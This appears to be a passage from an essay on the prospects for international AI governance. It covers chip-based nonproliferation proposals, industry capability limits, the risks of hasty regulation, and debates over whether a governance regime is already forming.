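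A deal among a few states could come sooner than a global one, if those states controlled something everyone else needed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks advanced chips meet this condition. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes an international AI agency backed by a chip agreement, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. He accepts that this may take years or decades, but thinks it could grow step by step out of the national AI safety institutes and the summits.

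That path has already become harder. Chesterman notes that within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and "action" had replaced "safety" in the title of the 2025 summit. Rivals may also see a chip club as a way of keeping America ahead. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to the others.

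Researchers also disagree about how much a chip agreement could control. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, an agreement could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months unless it also restricted what its members' companies published. Belfield's case assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, and he says better algorithms would weaken his case.

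AI might help with the negotiations. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that share their governments' secrets with each other, work out a deal, report only the result and forget the rest. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that the openness needed to reassure a rival also exposes a state to attack. But each government would still need to verify that the other's delegate had forgotten the secrets.

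### Slowing AI down

If institutions can't move much faster, another option is to slow AI development. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also insist that companies must continue to build smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

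A limit on AI models requires a way to measure them. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The 400-gram limit on explosive bullets failed in a similar way, because it stayed fixed while armies' needs changed.

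Companies don't need parliaments to ratify an agreement, so they could start within months. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told the organisers of the July statement that he would prefer the companies to design such mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. But each company would fall behind by slowing down alone, and none could easily check the others. Checking would be harder than under the naval treaty of 1922, when anyone could count battleships, because a company can keep its best model and that model's perplexity secret. OpenAI also has conflicting aims, since the June plan in which it asked for the ability to slow down lists building an automated AI researcher among its goals.

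MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that safety rules strict enough to slow AI would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. States would then need one agreement to gain time to negotiate another. The first agreement could be much simpler, since it might involve only two governments and a handful of companies, but it would still need some way to catch cheating.

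They also suggest that a leading country could build a large lead and use some of it to proceed more cautiously. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz summarises, casts doubt on this. Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and Ord expects that AI's key ideas would leak about as fast even under similar protection, so rivals would stay close behind.

### Acting too fast, or copying the wrong model

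Hasty regulation can also do harm. Chesterman gives the example of the United States falling behind in stem cell research after its 2001 restrictions. Under a literal reading of a 1984 American computer crime law, people could go to prison for sharing a password with their spouse. Chesterman also cites the opposite mistake, two decades of inaction on social media.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that emergency powers tend to grow. States didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, and it relied on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, so governments trying to stop its spread would have to control more and more research and publication. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm, for example by protecting hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures need no treaty, so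 they would reduce the damage even if a regime came late. But resilience also depends on governments acting quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions "will have to react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". They acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

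Other critics think an "IAEA for AI" is the wrong goal even if there is time to build one. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, nobody can withhold its ingredients as exporters withhold uranium, and its value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. They would adapt existing institutions and take bodies like ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union as models. The United States goes further at the UN, where it resists global governance in general, while Horowitz and Kahn want international standards.

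Their argument works well against copying the NPT's export controls but is less convincing against inspection, since inspectors could visit the few companies that train the most capable models without controlling every chip. Their alternative would not necessarily be quicker, either. Aviation's first treaty came 10.2 years after Blériot's flight, and ICAO's compulsory audits came much later. Their approach would save time mainly where a body already exists and governments let it take on AI.

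### Is it already too late to choose?

A general feeling that nothing can be done often lies behind the three premises. Maas calls this "epistemic and political pessimism" and rejects both the epistemic claim that AI's future is too speculative to plan for and the political claim that it is too inevitable to change. In Chesterman's account, Maas sees a regime already forming out of many overlapping bodies and rules, which lets states experiment and learn from one another. On that view, asking when states will found *the* regime for AI is partly a mistake, because they may never agree on a single text or agency to date it from.

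Human rights law offers some support. It began with commitments that many states accepted because they demanded little, and became stricter over decades. But the pessimist thinks states don't have decades, and so far the commitments on AI haven't been broad. In 2024 the UN counted seven leading AI initiatives outside its own system. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

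Chesterman mainly objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do about AI without explaining why those with power would do it. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Governments can still constrain these companies, as American controls on chip exports show, but governments also reverse their policies. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of some models' weights, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

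This is a good reason to doubt that a regime will come soon, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Since Maas's book appeared, some of the people who make those decisions have themselves asked for limits. But Chesterman has observed that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal, so little may come of these requests.
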